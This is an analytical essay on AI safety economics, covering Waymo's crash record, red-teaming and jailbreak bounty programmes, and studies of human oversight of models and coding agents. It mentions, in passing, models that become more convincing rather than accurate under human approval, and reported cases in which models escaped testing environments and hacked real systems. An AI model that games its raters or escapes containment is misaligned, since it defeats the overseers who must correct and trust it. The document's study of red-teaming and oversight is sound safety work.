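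Estimates of Waymo's safety advantage depend heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the wider urban area and didn't adjust for unreported crashes, put it at 1.27. Waymo's injury rate is lower than either figure, but a single percentage would make the size of its advantage look much more certain than it is.

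Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Drivers of the newer cars therefore closed little of the gap with Waymo.

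Some of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from empty cars. The Waymo had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober professional would be harder to beat. One New York report claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than the city's existing for-hire cars, but Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says that finding is wrong.

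Deaths are too rare to compare precisely. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says nobody has enough data on fatalities yet. At the human rate in the data Teoh and colleagues used, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, so one or two more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

These results also don't extend to other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Waymo's former rival Cruise also removed the driver, but stopped driverless operation in October 2023. That year, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

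### What made it possible to remove the driver

Waymo spent years and a great deal of money before it could do without a supervising driver. Its application for driverless operation described nearly a decade of work, 5 million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. It also kept a separate fleet with test drivers, so it still needed people to find the system's faults. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that the company was still seeking more than $15 billion at a valuation of nearly $100 billion.

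Scale helps to justify such spending. Driving 271 million miles at an assumed average of 15 mph takes about 18 million hours, or a year's work for 10,000 drivers. A software improvement can benefit every car in the fleet, while a company that relies on supervising drivers has to pay, train and monitor each one. A smaller organisation couldn't spread the cost of development so widely.

Driving also produces outcomes that a company can count, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and compare with those of human drivers. These counts also show where further software improvements would help less. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

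Waymo also limits where its cars drive. In Nashville, for example, teenagers can use the service across 50 square miles, according to Waymo (2026). Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* points out that the cars did almost no driverless freeway driving before November 2025, while about a quarter of human driving is on freeways. A carmaker whose customers expect to drive anywhere can't set such limits.

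Waymo still uses people for remote assistance, advising the car from a distance when it needs help. This job differs from watching the road for an error that needs correcting within a second, and it doesn't require a person in every car. But robotaxi companies reveal little about how often remote staff intervene or what happens when they do, so outsiders can't calculate how much of Waymo's safety record depends on these people, or what training them better would be worth.

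## Red-teaming: skilled people who look for failures before release

Waymo kept a fleet with test drivers to continue finding faults in its software, and AI companies use red-teamers for much the same purpose. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail to find its faults before others do. When engineers repair a fault that a red-teamer found, every later use is protected, whereas someone who checks a chatbot's everyday answers can correct only the answers they see.

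Suppose a chatbot has a fault that leads to a harmful answer in one conversation in 100,000, and people will have a billion conversations with it. If nobody repairs the fault, it will cause 10,000 harmful answers. If a red-teamer finds it in 500 hours and engineers repair it before release, they prevent all of them. A reviewer who reads one random conversation a minute would need about 1,700 hours to find one harmful answer.

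The value of a red-teaming programme is roughly

V = F × s × H

where F is the number of different faults that red-teamers find, s is the share that engineers repair, and H is the average harm that each repaired fault would have done. Better red-teamers raise F. Money spent on the system can raise s, or produce a system with fewer faults to find.

### When one remaining fault is enough

The formula treats each fault as doing its damage separately. That suits faults that ordinary users run into by accident, but someone who wants to misuse a model goes looking for faults and may need only one. If a model has N faults, and attackers have a chance q of finding each, the chance that they find at least one is

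1 − (1 − q)^N.

If a system has ten faults and attackers have a 30% chance of succeeding with each (both figures are invented), they succeed with at least one 97% of the time. Repairing five faults lowers this only to 83%, while repairing nine lowers it to 30%. The first repair cuts the attackers' chance by about one percentage point and the last by 30, so a programme that repairs half of what it finds gives little protection against determined attackers.

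In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues on Microsoft's red team doubt that anyone can repair every fault, and argue that the aim should be to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They also think harmful content is probably worse when a model gives it to someone who wasn't trying to get it, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

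### Who does the searching

Microsoft set up its in-house team in 2018. By October 2024, it had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products.

Other programmes hire crowdworkers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 in the US, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from its models. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so the total was roughly $66,000. The workers rated about 35% of their attempts successful, which works out to about $5 per success. But some repeated the same attempt with small changes because they earned more by working faster, so finding a new fault usually cost more than $5.

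Companies also offer bounties, which pay outsiders only for what they find. Anthropic used two bounties to test classifiers, separate AI filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on every test question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results.

| Programme | Active participants | Estimated hours | Money | Result |
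|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty on a prototype | 183 | Over 3,000 | Up to $15,000 offered | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 | $55,000 paid | Four winners, one with a clearly universal jailbreak |

If people find faults at a steady rate, 3,000 hours without a success rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about one per 1,000 hours. That result doesn't rule out success by attackers who together spend 10,000 hours. The prototype was also impractical, because it refused too many harmless questions. Filters and overseers can both block more attacks simply by setting a lower threshold for blocking.

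The public demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer counted, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the test. Even so, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days.

The $55,000 averages about $15 per hour of participants' time, though most participants received nothing. Prizes have to grow as successes become rarer to keep average pay the same, as with Yin and colleagues' payments to checkers. Companies have been raising their rewards. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its payment for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Its top security reward, for exceptional critical flaws, rose to nearly $172,000 that autumn, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). The security company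 Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

A bug bounty can run before or after release. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier system that participants received early. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is an ongoing search for faults in deployed systems and also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks.

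Outside organisations also do some of this work. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested other prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers. By November 2026, the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture had "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

### What makes a good red-teamer

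In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming programme, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers made 80% of the attempts. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that some workers were much better than others at getting harmful answers. The workers were anonymous, so the researchers could not test whether background explained the difference.

Puzzles built by the security firm Dreadnode produced a similar spread. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed attempts by 1,674 people to defeat the protections on 30 practice systems. About 41% of them never solved one. The most active person made 37,698 of the 214,271 attempts.

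A company could therefore gain a lot by testing applicants on a set of practice systems and hiring those who do well. Bounties also select for skill, since they pay only those who succeed. Anthropic also screened for experience in its private bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that most of the 405 people invited said they had done red-teaming before, and some did it full time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, so the result can't show how much their experience helped.

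There is less evidence on training, because none of these studies compares people before and after a course. Better instructions are a cheap alternative. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a Google DeepMind model. Each person received a randomly generated assignment that named the rule to test, the kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, the group of people at risk. The conversations covered the target area more evenly than those in two earlier collections, at no extra cost. DeepMind also paid people for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

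Instructions help only if they direct red-teamers to the right risks. Weidinger and colleagues also sorted conversations by subject and included a sample that real users had flagged for bad model behavior. Advice, recommendations, software and image analysis accounted for 44% of the flagged conversations, but for no more than 1.3% of those in any of the three red-teaming collections. Although users also flag answers that are merely unhelpful, and the red-teamers were told to look for other things, the gap is large enough that a company should compare its red-teamers' assignments with its users' complaints.

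Domain knowledge matters most when judging a model's output. Microsoft found AI judges adequate for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it called in specialists. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 programme sometimes asked for dangerous technical instructions but may not have known enough to tell whether the answers would work. Specialists may still be rare in red-teaming research. None of the 22 researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

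People disagree about what counts as a fault even when the questions aren't technical. When three reviewers and the original worker rated the same conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. DeepMind's project asked two raters for their reasons and brought in a third if the two differed widely. It also found that raters who belonged to the group an answer might insult gave more sensitive ratings. This supports hiring raters with varied backgrounds, but attacking a model is a different job from rating its answers.

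### People against automated search

On Dreadnode's puzzles, people who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only about 5% of attempts involved automation, so most people could have tried it but didn't.

The gap probably overstates how much automation would help an average red-teamer, because people chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been more skilled. Mulla and colleagues also classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which puts the most persistent people in that group. On certain puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand often took about a fifth as long as those who automated.

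AI agents can now search for failures themselves. *AIRTBench* (2025) compared agents from early to mid-2025 with human solvers. On one of the easier puzzles, people took 41.6 hours on average, while the fastest models took 0.4 to 1.4 minutes. The human times must include long breaks, since the average for the hardest puzzle was 2,440 hours, or more than three months. No agent solved the hardest puzzle, and three models solved another very hard one, but only in one run out of ten. The models tested are now well behind the best, so agents may since have solved more.

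A one-in-ten success rate is usable when runs are cheap and a computer can confirm each success, as it can on these puzzles. It is much less useful when a specialist has to read every result to decide whether the model gave dangerous medical advice. Automation then produces more candidate faults, but the specialist's time limits how many can be checked.

Automated graders can partly remove that limit, but they make mistakes of their own. The grader in Anthropic's demonstration refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that an improved procedure would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Across hundreds of thousands of submissions, that would be hundreds of wrong results, though most participants asked the grader to try again.

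Automated search also covers more categories of fault. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods using the same number of queries for each. The automated framework it proposes was the only one with strong coverage of all six categories, and manual search missed one category completely. People take longer to write each query, so automation would do even better if the methods had equal budgets instead of equal numbers of queries, unless people think of attacks that it would never generate.

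Anthropic's results suggest that skilled people can find failures that automated tests miss. The company also tested its classifiers automatically with 10,000 generated attacks, many modelled on known ones. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They used 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of harmless questions by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points. Improving the system therefore brought a large safety gain. But the 4.4% was an average over known kinds of attack, and it did not show what the public demonstration later revealed, that a person could find one approach that worked on all eight questions.

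Microsoft therefore uses both people and software. Its operators choose which harms to look for, and its tool, PyRIT, generates variations, runs them and scores the results. Repeated runs also show how often a fault occurs, which helps estimate H. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argues that experts from many fields must supply the first examples before automation can take over. If so, a chemist or a nurse could contribute far more in a day by supplying such examples than by testing one answer after another.

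### Finding more faults than anyone repairs

Microsoft's red team only finds faults, and the product teams repair them, so the red team has no control over s. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if a company improves one part of the process without the other.

| Change | Faults found | Share repaired | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Better red-teamers, repairs keep pace | 150 | 40% | 60 |
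| Better red-teamers, no extra engineers | 150 | 27% | 40 |
| Same red-teamers, more engineers | 100 | 70% | 70 |

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, say that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". If engineers can repair only 40 faults, finding another 50 prevents no harm unless some of the new ones are worse and engineers repair those first. It can also increase the danger if the list leaks. The number of faults found is therefore a poor measure of a red-teaming programme. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their operations in detail but don't report how many faults they found or how many the product teams repaired.

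Some faults are easy to repair. Microsoft's team found one in a video-processing application that relied on an outdated component. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network, which should also limit the damage from any later faults in it.

Faults inside a model are harder to fix. Engineers often can't tell why a model gave a harmful answer, how often it will do so again, or which other requests would have the same effect. Blocking one request may leave many similar ones unblocked, so a useful repair has to cover a whole class of failures.

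In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming programme, the chatbot offered two answers after each turn and the worker marked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train a second model that scores answers for harmlessness, then tried two ways of using the scores. In the first, the chatbot generated 16 answers and kept the two rated least harmful. This made chatbots the hardest to attack, though often because their answers became evasive. In the second, the researchers trained the chatbot itself to earn high scores, and larger chatbots trained this way were harder to attack than smaller ones. Both methods still let some harmful answers through.

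An easier repair, giving the model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, had looked effective on a fixed set of test questions but made almost no difference against people trying to cause failures. Red-teamers can therefore keep a company from relying on a repair that doesn't work, a benefit the simple formula leaves out.

Repairs can also create new faults, so Microsoft alternated testing and repair over several rounds when it developed its Phi-3 models. Between rounds, a company needs to know whether red-teamers find less because the system is better or because they searched less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore counts serious faults per thousand queries. A fault is serious if one attack gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with scores at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The count leaves out participants whose queries rarely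 trigger the classifiers, since they may not be attacking the system. On this measure, the newest version did better than the earlier ones.

### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he says the pause would last until the company could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with development.

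A repair prevents more harm if the company delays release until it is finished. Suppose people will use a model evenly over a year, and its safeguards need two months' work. If the company releases the model immediately, about 17% of all use happens before the repair, compared with none if it waits. The delay could prevent more than 17% of the harm, because attackers may do most of their damage while a fault is new. However, everyone else loses two months of a useful product, and the company loses the revenue.

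More red-teamers would not have been a good substitute, because once a company knows that its classifiers fall short in every area, further examples of what they miss help little until engineers build better classifiers. Amodei's decision shows where Anthropic expected extra effort to help most, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic was right.

Separately, the company decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay.

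In an earlier project, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

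Even a 1% false alarm rate leaves people with many false flags to review. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations the model correctly flags 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 10,000 others. The model gives each flagged conversation a priority score so that reviewers can start with the most serious. This kind of monitoring finds the faults that people actually exploit, which red-teamers can only guess at, but only after someone has started to exploit them.

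Looking for faults just before public release may also be too late for some of them. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Anthropic has since limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Red-teamers have to start looking for faults of this kind before a company uses the model internally.

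## Checking the work of language models and agents

Red-teamers look for faults before release, but a language model still makes mistakes in ordinary use. People check its work in two roles. They stop bad output before it does harm, as when an editor corrects a false sentence or a programmer rejects faulty code. They also rate outputs during training, and the model learns to produce answers that people would rate highly, as Anthropic's chatbot did from its red-teamers' choices.

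Someone who checks finished work raises the catch rate, c. A good rater also lowers the error rate, p, because the model learns from the ratings. Training raters is therefore a way of improving the system, so the two investments are not separate in this case.

### When a model learns from its checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a fact-checking AI that Google DeepMind built to imitate people's demonstrations of good fact-checking. Before writing the demonstrations, these people worked through a long tutorial on what counts as accurate and how to handle difficult cases. Their training therefore influenced how the AI checks facts, although nobody measured how much worse it would have been with untrained demonstrators.

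Poor ratings do the reverse. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and catch a share c of the wrong ones. The share of answers they approve is

1 − pc.

If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and raters catch 60% of those and approve everything else, they approve 88% of all answers. The developer then trains the model to win more approval, and the approval rate rises to 92%. The model may have become more accurate, with errors down to 13.3%. Or it may still be wrong 20% of the time but more convincing, so that raters catch only 40% of its errors. Approval is 92% either way, but 5.3% of all answers are wrong and approved in the first case, and 12% in the second.

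Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a model on fallible human approval can make its wrong answers harder for people to spot.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the same problem with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or browsing the web. A tired user approves an agent's plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, the agent learns to write confident plans that are easy to skim, and the next user looks even less closely. They argue that this could happen but don't measure how often it does.

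They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. In the example above, experts who rechecked 500 approved answers would find about 29 errors if the model had become more accurate and about 65 if it had become more convincing.

### Judges who know the AI is usually right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked for it in people judging an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would score about 75%.

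In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. They were right 55% of the time beforehand and 71% afterwards, still below the AI's own score. Half of them prepared by reading AI-written arguments for both answers, which made no significant difference to overall accuracy but did help on the questions the AI got wrong. Offering a £6 bonus had no detectable effect.

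In 72 conversations, the person ended up with the right answer although the AI had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, people got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from facts they had asked for separately, or did both. In another 20, the AI simply gave the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will stop working on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

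The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time. Each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw GPT-4's answer first, and half also received a list of AI-written research questions, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the list were likely to help.

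Research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken support for any part of the AI's reasoning as support for its conclusion. At $17.50 a question, the research cost at least $89,000 and produced answers no more accurate than the AI's own.

Another ten people had web search but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 12 percentage points, compared with the 6 or so expected by chance if all ten were equally able. Among people who saw the AI's answers, it was 4 to 6. Seeing the answers may have brought both strong and weak judges closer to the AI's level. Ten people is a small group, but the result is a reason to test prospective checkers without AI help.

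Recchia and colleagues also tested whether the methods of good judges could improve a model. After the first experiment, they had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The best imitation raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because long exchanges made it reconsider its first answer. After the second experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top scorers had done their research. This worked no better than simply asking GPT-4o the question. An organisation can't assume that what makes someone a good overseer will also improve the model.

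### Showing raters evidence instead of verdicts

AI assistants can also help raters find errors. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues built an early one, CriticGPT, which pointed out bugs in code. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues overcame this limit by giving people only the cases where the AI was unsure. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini. Their AI splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

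The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and individual online workers were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of workers was right 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work, with about 70 people in each group. Only one of the nine significantly improved accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. People who saw search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, scored 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for people without help.

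| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Showing people the verdict made them better at agreeing with the AI when it was correct but much worse at catching its errors. Showing them only the evidence avoided this decline in catching errors.

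Practice had a similar effect to seeing evidence. When the researchers returned to the same pool of workers, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences, they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier group that saw evidence. There was no control group, and weaker workers may have dropped out, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. At this level, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing workers everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their scores.

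| Who rates the sentences | Accuracy | Errors in 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people rating doubtful cases | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with people seeing evidence | 91.3% | 167 |
| AI, with practised people rating doubtful cases | 90.3% | 186 |
| The same, with practised people seeing evidence | 90.5% | 182 |

Dividing the work removed 31 errors, and the evidence display appears to have removed another 38. Practice may explain some of that second reduction, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Among the practised workers, the evidence display removed only four more errors. Training and tooling partly replaced each other here, so an organisation that paid for both would get less than the sum of their separate gains. A bonus of an hour's wage for good accuracy did not improve overall results.

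The best arrangement makes 69 fewer errors than the AI alone. At about six ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, it takes roughly 110 hours of human work, or 1.6 hours for each error avoided. An AI with 29% fewer errors would achieve the same result without raters. That improvement is realistic because this AI used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. In the fact-checking experiment with selective automation, replacing GPT-4o with a newer model that could search the web cut the AI's errors by about half.

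About 125 of the AI's 236 errors were in sentences where it was confident, which people never saw. Training raters could therefore remove at most about 42 of the 167 errors left in the best arrangement, while a better AI could remove any of them. These figures are slightly biased in favour of dividing the work, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the results.

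### What people miss when they oversee agents

An agent takes many steps, and any one of them can go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of a harmful error, a task of 50 steps has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. The user may have to approve actions along the way as well as judge the result.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the finished code. Much of this oversight prevents errors, so counting only the errors it catches understates its value.

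The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found agent-written code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers expect less experienced users to find oversight harder.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when code passes automatic checks but is wrong. They had 36 people complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the checks fail in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

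People readily dealt with the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. They were about equally confident whether they caught a defect or missed it, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. An employer therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which code needs a second look.

Python skill made a large difference. Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so hiring people who use agents often is a poor substitute for hiring good programmers. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

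After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4% after this feedback, while their average confidence stayed almost the same (4.17 and 4.09). By the break-even formula for full review, this improvement has the same effect as using an agent that makes 33% fewer silent errors. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. But a few minutes of feedback costs far less than a new model, and an employer could easily test it with a control group.

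The effect of a visible failure seems to fade quickly. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. If this holds in larger samples, occasional planted errors will do little to keep reviewers alert.

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although the longer time includes repairing the code. More thorough automatic checks may help a team under pressure more than extra training would, because they expose silent defects so that nearly anyone will notice them, though someone still has to know which requirements to test.

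### Better displays of an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies, with 12 people in each, on whether a better display helps people check an agent that uses a web browser. The studies began with the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. People found it long and tiring to review. In a task to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

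The second study compared three types of summary of finished tasks. A specification, which sets out what the task required, was the most useful for finding errors, and a flowchart of the agent's process was the least useful. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that lists the requirements and the assumptions the agent has made. People using it found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to be meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

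With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. On this evidence, the new display mainly saves time. That could still reduce harm if people use the time to review more work, but higher confidence in wrong answers could lead them to review less.

### When overseeing turns into redoing the work

People may also misunderstand what the job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer themselves, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

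Workshop participants who oversaw an AI grader had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline grades, or learned the AI's weaknesses and looked for points it had awarded without good reason. They also wanted a clearer explanation of their responsibilities. The workshops looked at how people approached the work and didn't establish which approach catches more errors, but regrading everything gives up the time the AI was supposed to save. Before paying for a course, an employer could tell overseers how many answers to check, how to choose them, and when to stop and report that the AI is unreliable.

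### Whether overseers deserve as much attention as agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat overseers' needs as seriously as an agent's capabilities. Bainbridge argued that relying on a machine weakens the skill and attention needed to oversee it, and Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents.

They want developers to build in some steps that deliberately slow users down, such as having users record their own judgment before they see the agent's. They also want employers to schedule breaks, have staff practise the task without AI, and plant known errors to find out when someone has stopped paying attention. They acknowledge that users may dislike being slowed down, and that an employer could use records of missed errors to judge staff instead of supporting them.

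Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. They argue that tired people don't read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. The Microsoft studies support the concern about misplaced confidence. DeepMind's results are more encouraging about tools, since raters did better when they saw evidence without the AI's conclusions.

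A more serious objection is that models now have more knowledge than most of the people checking them. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy adds less as models' knowledge gaps shrink, and training people to question a model won't restore the advantage if they can't recognise a wrong answer.

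The objection is strong for short factual questions, where DeepMind's AI beat the average rater by more than 12 points. It is weaker for agents acting on someone's behalf, because the user may know things the agent can't always work out, such as which museum they want to visit or which files matter. In the first Microsoft study, people often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working, so better models will still need to ask them.

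Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate costs, and treating overseers as equally important need not mean spending equally on them. The experiments support spending on a few skilled people rather than training everyone who uses a model. In an online discussion of the DeepMind study, a reader suggested that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a human committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the AI's predictions were accurate.

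The researchers' own experiment depended on trained fact-checkers. Three of them labelled each of the 1,918 sentences, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. If the fact-checkers made a mistake, the study could count a correct AI answer as wrong, and a developer who trained a model on their labels would teach it the same mistake.

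## How to divide an oversight budget

An organisation choosing between better overseers and a better AI can't take the answer from someone else's figures, because error rates, caseloads and staff differ too much from place to place. It has to collect its own, and a workable procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the error rate, the review share, the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overrides.
2. Estimate what each option would cost over several years and how many escaped errors it would prevent.
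3. Try the options with the lowest cost per error prevented on a small scale.
4. Fund the one that does best.
5. Measure again before spending more, because each purchase changes the value of the others.

### Measuring the four rates

The organisation can read the review share from its logs. To estimate the error rate, someone experienced has to judge a random sample of the system's outputs without seeing what the system or the overseer decided. A sample of 1,500 outputs would show an error rate of 3% to within about 0.9 percentage points.

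States audit payments on a large scale in SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. Each month, they draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*).

An organisation with several kinds of output also has to decide how many checks each kind gets. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) sets each task's share of the checks by multiplying the task's importance by the uncertainty left after the AI's prediction, dividing by the cost of a check, and taking the square root. If two tasks are alike except that one is four times as important, it gets twice as many checks. Nobody knows the uncertainty in advance, so the method estimates it as the checks come in. On artificial data, the method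 needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer, so an even split is a reasonable way to begin.

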